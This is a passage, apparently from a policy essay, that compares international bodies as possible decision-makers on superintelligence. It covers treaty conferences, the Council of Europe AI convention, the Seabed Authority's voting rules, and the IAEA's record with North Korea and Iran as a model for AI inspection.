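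The summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lends some support to the activists who blamed Russia and the United States, since it gives the two countries' opposition as the cause. Such charges are hard to check because a consensus decision produces no list of votes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She also regretted that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

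A majority vote would have achieved less than the frustrated campaigners seem to think, because each protocol to the convention binds only the states that accept it. Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and then ignored it. The objectors did stop a negotiation under UN auspices, which would have produced a text that critics could cite against them.

States that want stronger rules than a conference will accept can negotiate a separate treaty. In 1996 a review conference of the same convention agreed on only weak limits on landmines, and Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside it. They finished the Ottawa treaty the next year, and more than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. The 163 states that backed a call for negotiations on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee in October 2026 could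 also negotiate a treaty outside the convention.

For superintelligence, avoiding consensus in this way would probably produce a treaty among countries that have no leading laboratory. Consensus at least keeps the countries that do have one in the negotiations. Its defenders argue that a rule would not restrain states that objected to its adoption. That is often true, but requiring consensus gives those states little reason ever to stop objecting.

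### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It provides for a conference of the parties, which does not exist yet because the treaty is not in force. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified, in May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from members.

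If the conference does meet, it will not have the power to impose rules. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, explains that the conference would interpret the convention and monitor how the parties carried it out, but it is not a court and could not impose sanctions. It could discuss amendments, but the parties would have to accept them. Portfolio suggests that governments may find it easier to sign than to accept even this modest role, since over time the conference could build up common expectations of what the convention requires. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whom Portfolio cites, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal.

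The convention's scope would be a further obstacle. It does not cover national defence, and it generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing might interfere with human rights or democracy. A laboratory could argue that the research exclusion covers most of the work of building a superintelligence. The convention does require each party to consider whether particular uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides this for itself.

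States also choose how to apply the convention to companies. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to private firms directly, and Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. China took no part in the drafting, and the European Commission (2025) notes that states that did not take part can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force.

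### States that never join

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. All three built such weapons without breaking it. A single state outside a treaty on superintelligence might defeat that treaty's purpose.

The ozone treaty deals with outsiders better than the nuclear one did. Parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, but under Article 4(8) the conference can exempt an outsider that obeys the limits and reports its data. A government could therefore stay outside the treaty and avoid the ban by behaving as if it had joined. Every state had joined by 2009. The exemption also makes the pressure easier to defend morally, since it shows that the parties want other states' restraint, not just their signatures. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise withhold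 advanced chips from outsiders, except those that let inspectors into their data centres. Few companies control the supply of these chips, so the threat would be serious for most countries, but much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

### States that leave

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two sites that it had not declared, and suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and had only one day of notice left. Many governments disputed this, but the parties have never ruled on whether North Korea left. At one meeting that year, the chair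 held the country's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then demanded that it return to the treaty, but North Korea has carried out five more tests since.

A treaty doesn't have to allow withdrawal. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea is still a party, though few people would say it observes the Covenant's rules.

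Ordinary withdrawals from treaties often follow a dispute over monitoring or a new threat. Russia left the European convention on preventing torture on 1 November 2026, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*. It had already stopped cooperating with the convention's committee of experts, and its withdrawal ended the committee's right to monitor Russian prisons. Finland, a democracy with a good record of keeping treaties, left the Ottawa ban on landmines because it feared Russia.

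Either motive could apply to superintelligence, and three months' notice would be far too short. A state could prepare in secret, give notice, and have its laboratory running at full scale on the day its duties ended. A treaty could require several years' notice or give its parties no right to leave. But the harder a treaty is to leave, the fewer governments will ratify it, and the Senate would probably be especially reluctant.

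### Governments that consent against their people's wishes

In May 1960 Japan's prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, had police carry opposition members out of parliament and then pushed through approval of a new security treaty with the United States. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and Kishi resigned within weeks, but the treaty still binds Japan. Under international law, a head of government can commit the state to a treaty. The state can escape it on domestic grounds only if the consent manifestly broke a fundamental rule about who may make treaties, so unpopularity is not enough. Without this limit, no state could rely on another's signature, because a government could always claim later that its people had never agreed.

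The rule secures legal authority, but it does not answer Buchanan and Keohane's objection that an abusive government has no legitimacy to pass on. State consent also protects a government that refuses a treaty against its people's wishes. If most citizens of a country wanted a ban on superintelligence and their rulers did not, a conference could not bind the country to one.

Elections let democracies correct mistakes, but they also let a new government withdraw the country's consent to a treaty. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and no president asked the Senate for approval. A decades-long postponement of superintelligence would have to survive several such reversals.

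Majority rule moves decisions further from voters. A parliament approves the treaty once, and the conference can then make rules that no parliament votes on. In 2006 an American appeals court declined to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges thought that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, which the relevant American statute expressly covers, but it suggests that Congress would have to take some care in writing any conference's powers over AI companies into law.

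### A conference that could decide on superintelligence

A conference of the parties could decide on superintelligence if a treaty gave it that power and the states with the leading laboratories had joined. No such treaty is in force, and the existing drafts differ over which body would decide. If a treaty prohibited superintelligence, governments would make the main decision by ratifying the treaty. The conference would have the smaller but important job of keeping the prohibition up to date and perhaps deciding when to end it.

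Adjustment by majority would suit the first task. If the treaty capped the computation used to train a model, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, because better methods would let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Amendments would be too slow, since the Kigali amendment took more than two years to enter into force even for the states that wanted it. Adjustments to the ozone treaty took eight to ten months, which might also be too slow for AI, but the treaty could set a shorter notice period. Letting parties opt out would defeat the purpose of the cap, because the states with AI laboratories would be the most likely to object, as whaling countries were to limits on whaling.

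A vote to allow superintelligence differs from a vote on caps because it would expose the losing states to a danger of unknown size. The parties to the ozone treaty were setting phase-out dates for chemicals whose harm scientists could measure. It would be hard to claim that a government had accepted an unknown danger by agreeing to a clause about caps, so the treaty would have to include a clause stating plainly that the conference could grant permission and by what majority.

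The type of majority required would largely determine who held power. If the parties copied the ozone treaty's two groups, with leading AI countries in one and everyone else in the other, the first group might contain only the United States and China. A majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto. Counting votes by computing capacity, as the treaty's 1987 text counted them by CFC consumption, would probably give the United States a veto by itself. Either rule would recreate the Security Council veto in a different treaty, though Russia, France and Britain would not have one. Giving each state one vote would avoid this problem, but the United States would almost certainly refuse to join on those terms.

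### How a conference does on the four tests

A conference of treaty parties has whatever mandate its founding treaty gives it, and no conference currently has one that covers superintelligence. If governments wrote such a mandate, it would be clearer than the Security Council's, because each government would have agreed to rules on superintelligence specifically, rather than to a general power over threats to peace. Anyone who thinks that state consent is what makes international rules legitimate should therefore prefer a treaty conference to existing bodies.

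How representative a conference of treaty parties is depends largely on who joins. The ozone treaty requires separate majorities of rich and poor countries, which improves on the General Assembly's single count because neither group can impose a limit on the other. The treaty still gives Tuvalu and India equal votes. People in states outside it have no vote, even if its decision would kill or save them.

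Compliance with the ozone treaty has been good, and the parties have relied more on help than punishment. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadlines, other states paid to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no government had reported making it. They had detected the rise by sampling air thousands of kilometres from the source. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Training a model leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a treaty on AI would need people with the right to enter data centres and count chips.

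Governments are more accountable to one another at a conference than in the Security Council, because no party has a permanent seat and each must report its own figures. Citizens can follow the larger conferences through observers and published documents. People in a democracy who dislike a decision can press their government to seek a change or leave the treaty, but people in countries that never joined have no government taking part.

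## The International Seabed Authority: a body that already acts for humankind as a whole

Delegates at a conference of treaty parties represent the states that joined the treaty. A trustee, by contrast, must use its power for somebody else's benefit, as a guardian does with a child's inheritance. A body that decided on superintelligence as a trustee would owe a duty even to people whose governments had lost the vote or never joined. The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, already has a duty of this kind. It controls mining on the deep ocean floor and must act on behalf of everyone.

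### What the treaty gives to humankind

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that the countries with the best technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind instead. The Assembly adopted this principle in a declaration in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favour. The declaration was only a recommendation, but governments wrote the principle into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

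United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* covers the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction, which the Convention calls "the Area". Article 136 makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and all rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, "on whose behalf the Authority shall act". A company can own the minerals it brings up only if it acquires them under the Authority's rules, and nobody is to recognise ownership acquired any other way. Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind wherever people live, with particular regard to developing countries and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves.

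Article 157, in the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, limits the Authority to the powers that the Convention confers and any others it needs to exercise them, so it could not take up AI. The same article describes the Authority as the organisation through which member states control mining, on the basis of their sovereign equality. Only governments therefore vote on how to use rights that belong to humankind.

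A company that wants to explore or mine needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Sponsors must ensure their companies obey the rules, but a company can look for a small state to sponsor it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Tonga and Nauru, which has about 12,000 people. Both contracts cover areas the Authority had reserved for developing countries or for its own future mining arm, so a foreign company's shareholders stand to gain from a rule meant to help poor countries.

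### How the members vote

Every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the Authority. It had 171 member states plus the European Union in August 2026, according to Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). China, India and Russia belong, but the United States does not. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Only about 85 countries sent delegates to the July 2026 meetings, roughly half the membership and close to the quorum the Assembly needs.

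The Convention ranks the Assembly as the supreme organ, but governments weakened the Assembly before the Convention took effect. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) records that 61 states had ratified the Convention by July 1994, nearly all of them developing countries. Industrial countries had stayed out largely because of the mining rules. To bring them in, governments negotiated the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention where the two conflict. On any matter the Council also handles, the Assembly must now base its decisions on the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

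The Council has 36 members, and four groups of them, called chambers, have extra voting rights.

| Seats | Who fills them | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed | Their own |
| 4 | States from among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining | Their own |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same metals from mines on land | Their own |
| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as large populations or no coastline | Shared by all developing countries in these two rows |
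| 18 | States elected for geographical balance | Shared by all developing countries in these two rows; the others have none |

One of the consumer seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, if it wants the seat. That state is the United States, which would have to join the Convention before it could take the seat.

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three of the four investor states could therefore stop a measure that the other 33 members supported. This gives weight to the states with the most at stake, much as the ozone treaty's separate majorities do, but it also protects countries whose mines on land would lose business. The Convention requires consensus for regulations on mining.

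The rule for approving a particular mine works the other way. A committee of experts, the Legal and Technical Commission, first examines the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. If it does, the plan passes unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If 34 members wanted to reject a mine and two investor states wanted to allow it, the investor chamber would split two against two, short of a majority for rejection, and the mine would go ahead. A recommended plan also passes if the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days. If the Commission does not recommend the plan, approval needs the usual two thirds.

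The Authority could thus approve a mine that almost every government on its Council opposed. Governments accepted this in 1994 to reassure investors. Designers of a body for superintelligence would also have to choose what happens when neither side has enough votes, and that choice can matter more than the size of the required majority. If they copied the seabed rule, two governments could let a training run start even if the other 34 objected.

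### Whether to mine at all

The dispute is mostly about nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain cobalt, copper, manganese and nickel and take millions of years to form. Supporters of mining want the metals for batteries and to depend less on China, which refined 78% of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure in PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Opponents say that scientists have barely studied life on the deep seabed and that the damage might last for centuries.

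Greenpeace counted 46 states in favour of a moratorium on mining after the meetings of July 2026, according to *Greenpeace* on the Czech site Ekolist.cz. They make up about a quarter of the membership and include Mexico, Brazil and Britain. James Alix Michel, a former president of Seychelles, also argues for a pause in *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* (2026), calling it a commitment to sound science and not a rejection of progress. The proposal resembles a postponement of superintelligence, because mining would wait until scientists understood its effects.

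Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, wants governments to agree on a mining code now. She said before the July Assembly that without rules, people might repeat on the seabed the injustice and destruction that mining has caused on land (finanzen.at, *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026). Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity reply that a code would set off an irreversible process, because the Authority could then accept and approve mining applications.

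The 1994 agreement gives Carvalho's side a good argument, because supporters of a moratorium can block the mining regulations with one formal objection in the Council but may not be able to block mining itself. A state whose company plans to mine can demand that the Council finish the regulations within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in 2023. If a company now applied to mine, the Council would have to "consider and provisionally approve" its plan under whatever rules existed. Lawyers dispute whether the Council could still refuse, and in 2023 it declared that nobody should mine commercially before there were regulations.

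The members that back a moratorium have one other tool. A quarter of the Authority's members, or 43, can require the Assembly to ask judges whether a proposal before it complies with the Convention, and to postpone the vote until they answer. More than 43 members back a moratorium.

The July meetings settled little, and talks on the code will continue into 2027. Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reports that the Assembly gave mining companies provisional observer status and again put off an overdue review of whether the Authority was working effectively for the benefit of humankind. Repeatedly postponing this review makes the Authority hard to hold to account. The Authority also has a financial interest in allowing mining, because its members pay its running costs only until it has enough income from other sources, most obviously mining companies. A body funded by licence fees from AI developers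 would have a similar reason to approve their work.

### The American route around the Authority

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of its mining rules. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement, which met most of the American objections, but the Senate has never voted on either text. A 1980 law, which Congress meant as a stopgap until a treaty was ready, still lets US citizens and companies apply to mine the international seabed.

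In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under this law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American ocean and weather agency, began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. An American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Its sister companies hold contracts with the Authority for part of this area, so the same corporate group is seeking rights to the same nodules from two rival authorities.

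The United States holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which a state keeps if it has not joined the Convention. Critics answer that the ban on taking the common heritage has become customary law and binds every state. They can point to the 1970 vote, the 171 states that have joined, and the absence of any commercial mining so far. But the United States has objected to the Authority's control over mining since before the Convention took effect, which may exempt it from any such custom. The law does not clearly favor either side.

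The Authority cannot stop an American company by itself, but its members can make the company's business harder. They could refuse to recognise the company's title to the metal or bar their smelters from processing it. This might matter because the company is still looking for processing plants, either overseas or in the United States. Canada, where the parent company is incorporated, is also a member.

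So far the Authority has been cautious. Its experts marked the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries for "specific attention to possible non-compliance", and the two companies sued. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges at the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and give them the information they had requested about its inquiries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) notes that the Chamber had not used this power before. The orders make the Authority accountable in a way that the Security Council is not. But only member states, the Authority and its contractors or applicants can bring such cases. The first to win such an order were mining companies, and the people for whom the Authority holds the seabed in trust cannot sue there.

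The Council then extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, which Greenpeace called a reward for flouting international law. But the 1994 agreement requires the Council to grant an extension to a contractor that has tried in good faith to comply and could not finish for reasons beyond its control. The Authority was investigating, among other things, whether the company had acted in good faith.

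As 2026 ended, nobody had begun commercial mining anywhere. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the American application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would lead to an environmental impact statement and another round of public comment, not directly to a permit. The Metals Company expected to finish the process by early 2027, which looks optimistic. At an industry conference in Japan, senior NOAA official Erik Noble promised a first mining permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's favorable post, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. An American permit would be the first direct test of whether a trustee for humankind can protect what it holds in trust from a powerful state that never accepted the arrangement.

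### What carries over to superintelligence

A treaty on superintelligence could copy the Authority's contracts. A seabed contractor owes duties directly to the Authority, whose Council can order it to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An AI developer could accept similar terms in return for a licence.

The timing would be harder to copy. Governments agreed on the common heritage before anyone could mine the deep seabed at a profit or knew whose companies would do it, so they gave up little by agreeing to share. With superintelligence, governments already know which countries have the leading laboratories, and those countries expect to gain from them.

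The greatest difference between the seabed and superintelligence is territory. No state owned the deep seabed, so governments that agreed to share it gave up a claim that few could have used. Data centres are on national territory, belong to companies, and are already subject to national law. To put a trustee in charge of them, the United States and China would have to hand over powers that they hold and use today.

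The Authority has no say over seabed under national jurisdiction. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Interior Department leased more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa to a New York company, Wetstone, for $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre. Wetstone may only explore for now. The area holds the same kinds of metal as the international seabed, but it is under American jurisdiction. American Samoa's governor had opposed commercial mining as premature, and its residents cannot vote for president or elect a voting member of Congress. A data centre in Texas is in the same legal position, in that the national government decides, even when the people most affected have little control over it.

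Another idea in international law, the "common concern of humankind", fits AI better. The 1992 climate convention applies it to climate change, and it covers activities inside states because their effects reach everyone. Superintelligence would plainly qualify. But a common concern only gives governments a reason to cooperate. It does not transfer ownership or appoint a trustee with the power to decide, so decisions stay with governments.

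The argument that AI models are partly a common heritage, because developers trained them on the writing of millions of people, supports sharing the profits better than it supports a right to forbid the technology. Article 82 of the Convention is a precedent for such sharing. It requires a coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its own continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore to pay a share of the value after the first five years, rising to 7%. The Authority distributes the money among the Convention's members. Governments agreed to share the proceeds of resources under their own control, but each kept the right to decide whether to extract them.

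## An agency modeled on the IAEA: inspecting compliance with a rule made by others

The Seabed Authority writes the rules for mining and also decides who may mine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a narrower job. Its inspectors check whether governments are keeping their promises about nuclear weapons, but the agency did not write those promises and cannot change them. It has never had the power to control nuclear weapons, although people who propose "an IAEA for AI" often imagine a body with that kind of power over superintelligence.

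### What the agency may do

The IAEA began work in 1957, largely to help countries use nuclear energy. Its founding treaty, the Statute, requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses this help for military purposes. It may check a country's other nuclear work only if that country, or the parties to an agreement covering the work, ask it to. It can impose its safety standards only on its own operations and on projects it assists. It must respect the sovereign rights of states in everything it does.

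Nothing in the Statute forbids a country from building a nuclear weapon. France was already a member when it tested its first in 1960, and the test broke none of the agency's rules.

The prohibition comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which took effect in 1970 and is published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any, and in Article III they agree to let the IAEA check. The treaty recognises as nuclear-armed the five states that had exploded a device before 1967, and on disarmament it requires them only to negotiate in good faith. Governments agreed these terms among themselves, and the IAEA could not have excused North Korea from the ban or extended it to France.

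The five recognised nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer, so most inspections take place in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency would instead have to do most of its inspections in the United States and China, which have the leading laboratories.

A country that joins the treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare what they find with the declared amounts. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice in time if roughly a bomb's worth goes missing. The agency puts that at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

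Counting declared material does not reveal what a government has hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it, and Iran has never ratified its version.

Inspectors report problems to the agency's Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. The outgoing Board gives seats to the ten agency members most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced member from any region not represented among those ten. The whole membership elects the rest for two years. Each government on the Board has one vote and no veto, and most decisions need a simple majority.

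The Board, not the inspectors, decides whether a country has broken its agreement. Under Article XII of the Statute (printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), the Board must then tell the country to fix the breach immediately and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and suspend the country's membership rights. Any sanctions have to come from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own.

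Politics can influence the Board's decisions. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, not far below weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find a breach or report the country to the Council. The small quantity and South Korea's cooperation are a reasonable defence of that decision, but the country was also an American ally.

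### North Korea

When North Korea first admitted inspectors in 1992, it claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from the plant showed that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the process. The agency asked to see them, and North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

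On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China abstained. The following year North Korea left the IAEA.

A bargain with the United States achieved more. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to watch the frozen plants. The arrangement lasted until late 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned in 2007 for less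 than two years, and since then the agency has had to rely largely on satellite images.

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but the country still tested a bomb thirteen years after the Board first reported it to the Council. However, North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty and then built a bomb. Most others have let the agency check them without incident, so inspection seems to work well when a government wants others to believe it.

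### Iran

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not told the agency about. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in 2025.

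On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The account of what followed comes from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

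In June 2026 the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to its sites, and Iran rejected it as politicised, according to state-run PressTV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China had condemned the resolution and can veto any measure.

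In its November report, the agency could not say where Iran's uranium was, whether Iran was still enriching it, or whether any had gone to military use, though it did not claim that any had. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts the stockpile at 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) enriched to 60%. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

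Iran has let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but not into the bombed sites. At the November Board meeting, Grossi proposed gradual, technical steps to bring inspectors back. Iran, Russia and China answered that checks could not fully resume until the attacks and threats ended, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), a report by Al-Manar, a Hezbollah-linked outlet in Lebanon.

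Iran still has a legal duty to account for its uranium. But the Board's findings gave nobody a legal right to bomb Iran, and a government that expects an attack has a reason to hide what it has. AI inspectors would face the same problem, since an attacker could use their list of visited data centres to choose targets.

### From nuclear power to AI

Three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the comparison popular in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above some threshold of ability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed them. Such restrictions go beyond the IAEA's powers, since it can report that fuel is missing from a reactor but cannot tell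 a country how many reactors to run.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever did not want their proposed inspection agency to forbid superintelligence. They argued that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were trying to build superintelligence themselves, though they also asked for controls on their own work. They wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, and admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. So in their plan too, someone other than the inspectors would set the limits.

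António Guterres soon backed such an agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded. It argued that AI raises too many different problems, and divides the major powers too much, for one body to handle. It expected several overlapping institutions instead.

The idea returned on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider setting up an international institution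 that could write standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when a system crosses a threshold of ability.

According to the President of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed, though many journalists reported 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

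The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Others could still do so. Most of the governments pressing for global safeguards lead countries that use AI but don't have leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. These governments still have some power, since the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

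Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported. He and Stubb differed somewhat on where to put it. Stubb told Politico, according to the Romanian site DCNews, that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN, apparently a reference to Trump. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the proposal, because those groups are smaller and more focused.

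The IAEA itself might partly meet Stubb's concern. It reports to the UN but has its own treaty, members and budget, and a state can leave it without leaving the UN. The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. It could endorse an agency, but governments would still have to create one, and inspectors would need a treaty or some other consent before entering a data centre.

### Whether the proposed tasks amount to a decision

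Setting a standard comes close to deciding whether superintelligence may be built when the standard specifies the result a system must achieve, as well as how to test it. Requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence could never escape control would prevent anyone from building one, while requiring them only to publish their test results would let anyone proceed. States choose whether to adopt the IAEA's safety standards, so those standards have little force by themselves. An AI standard would determine what companies may build only if a treaty or national law required them to meet it. The people who wrote the standard would then share the decision with the governments that made it binding.

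Verification needs a rule to verify, and the Call does not contain one. "Enable" is also a cautious word that could mean sending inspectors or only developing methods for national inspectors to use. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, inspectors could count chips and estimate how much computation a laboratory had done. Finished models would be harder to track because a thief can copy a model file without removing the original, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory records.

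A meeting of states might produce a decision, but the states would be obliged only to meet, and if they disagreed, the company could carry on. They would also be meeting after a system had crossed a threshold, so they could decide whether anyone may build superintelligence only if the threshold lay well below it. Somebody would have to declare that a system had reached the threshold, and the laboratory's own government might prefer not to. The signatories left governments to negotiate the thresholds.

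None of these tasks would give the institution the power to forbid, permit or postpone superintelligence. The signatories do not seem to have wanted it to have that power, since they did not even ask for a slowdown.

### Whether expertise gives authority

Some people would give the agency more power because of its staff's expertise. Ministers cannot easily judge whether a training run is dangerous, and companies have a reason to play the danger down. Independent specialists with access to the laboratories should judge it better than either. On Raz's account, governments have a reason to follow the specialists' directions if they would act better by doing so.

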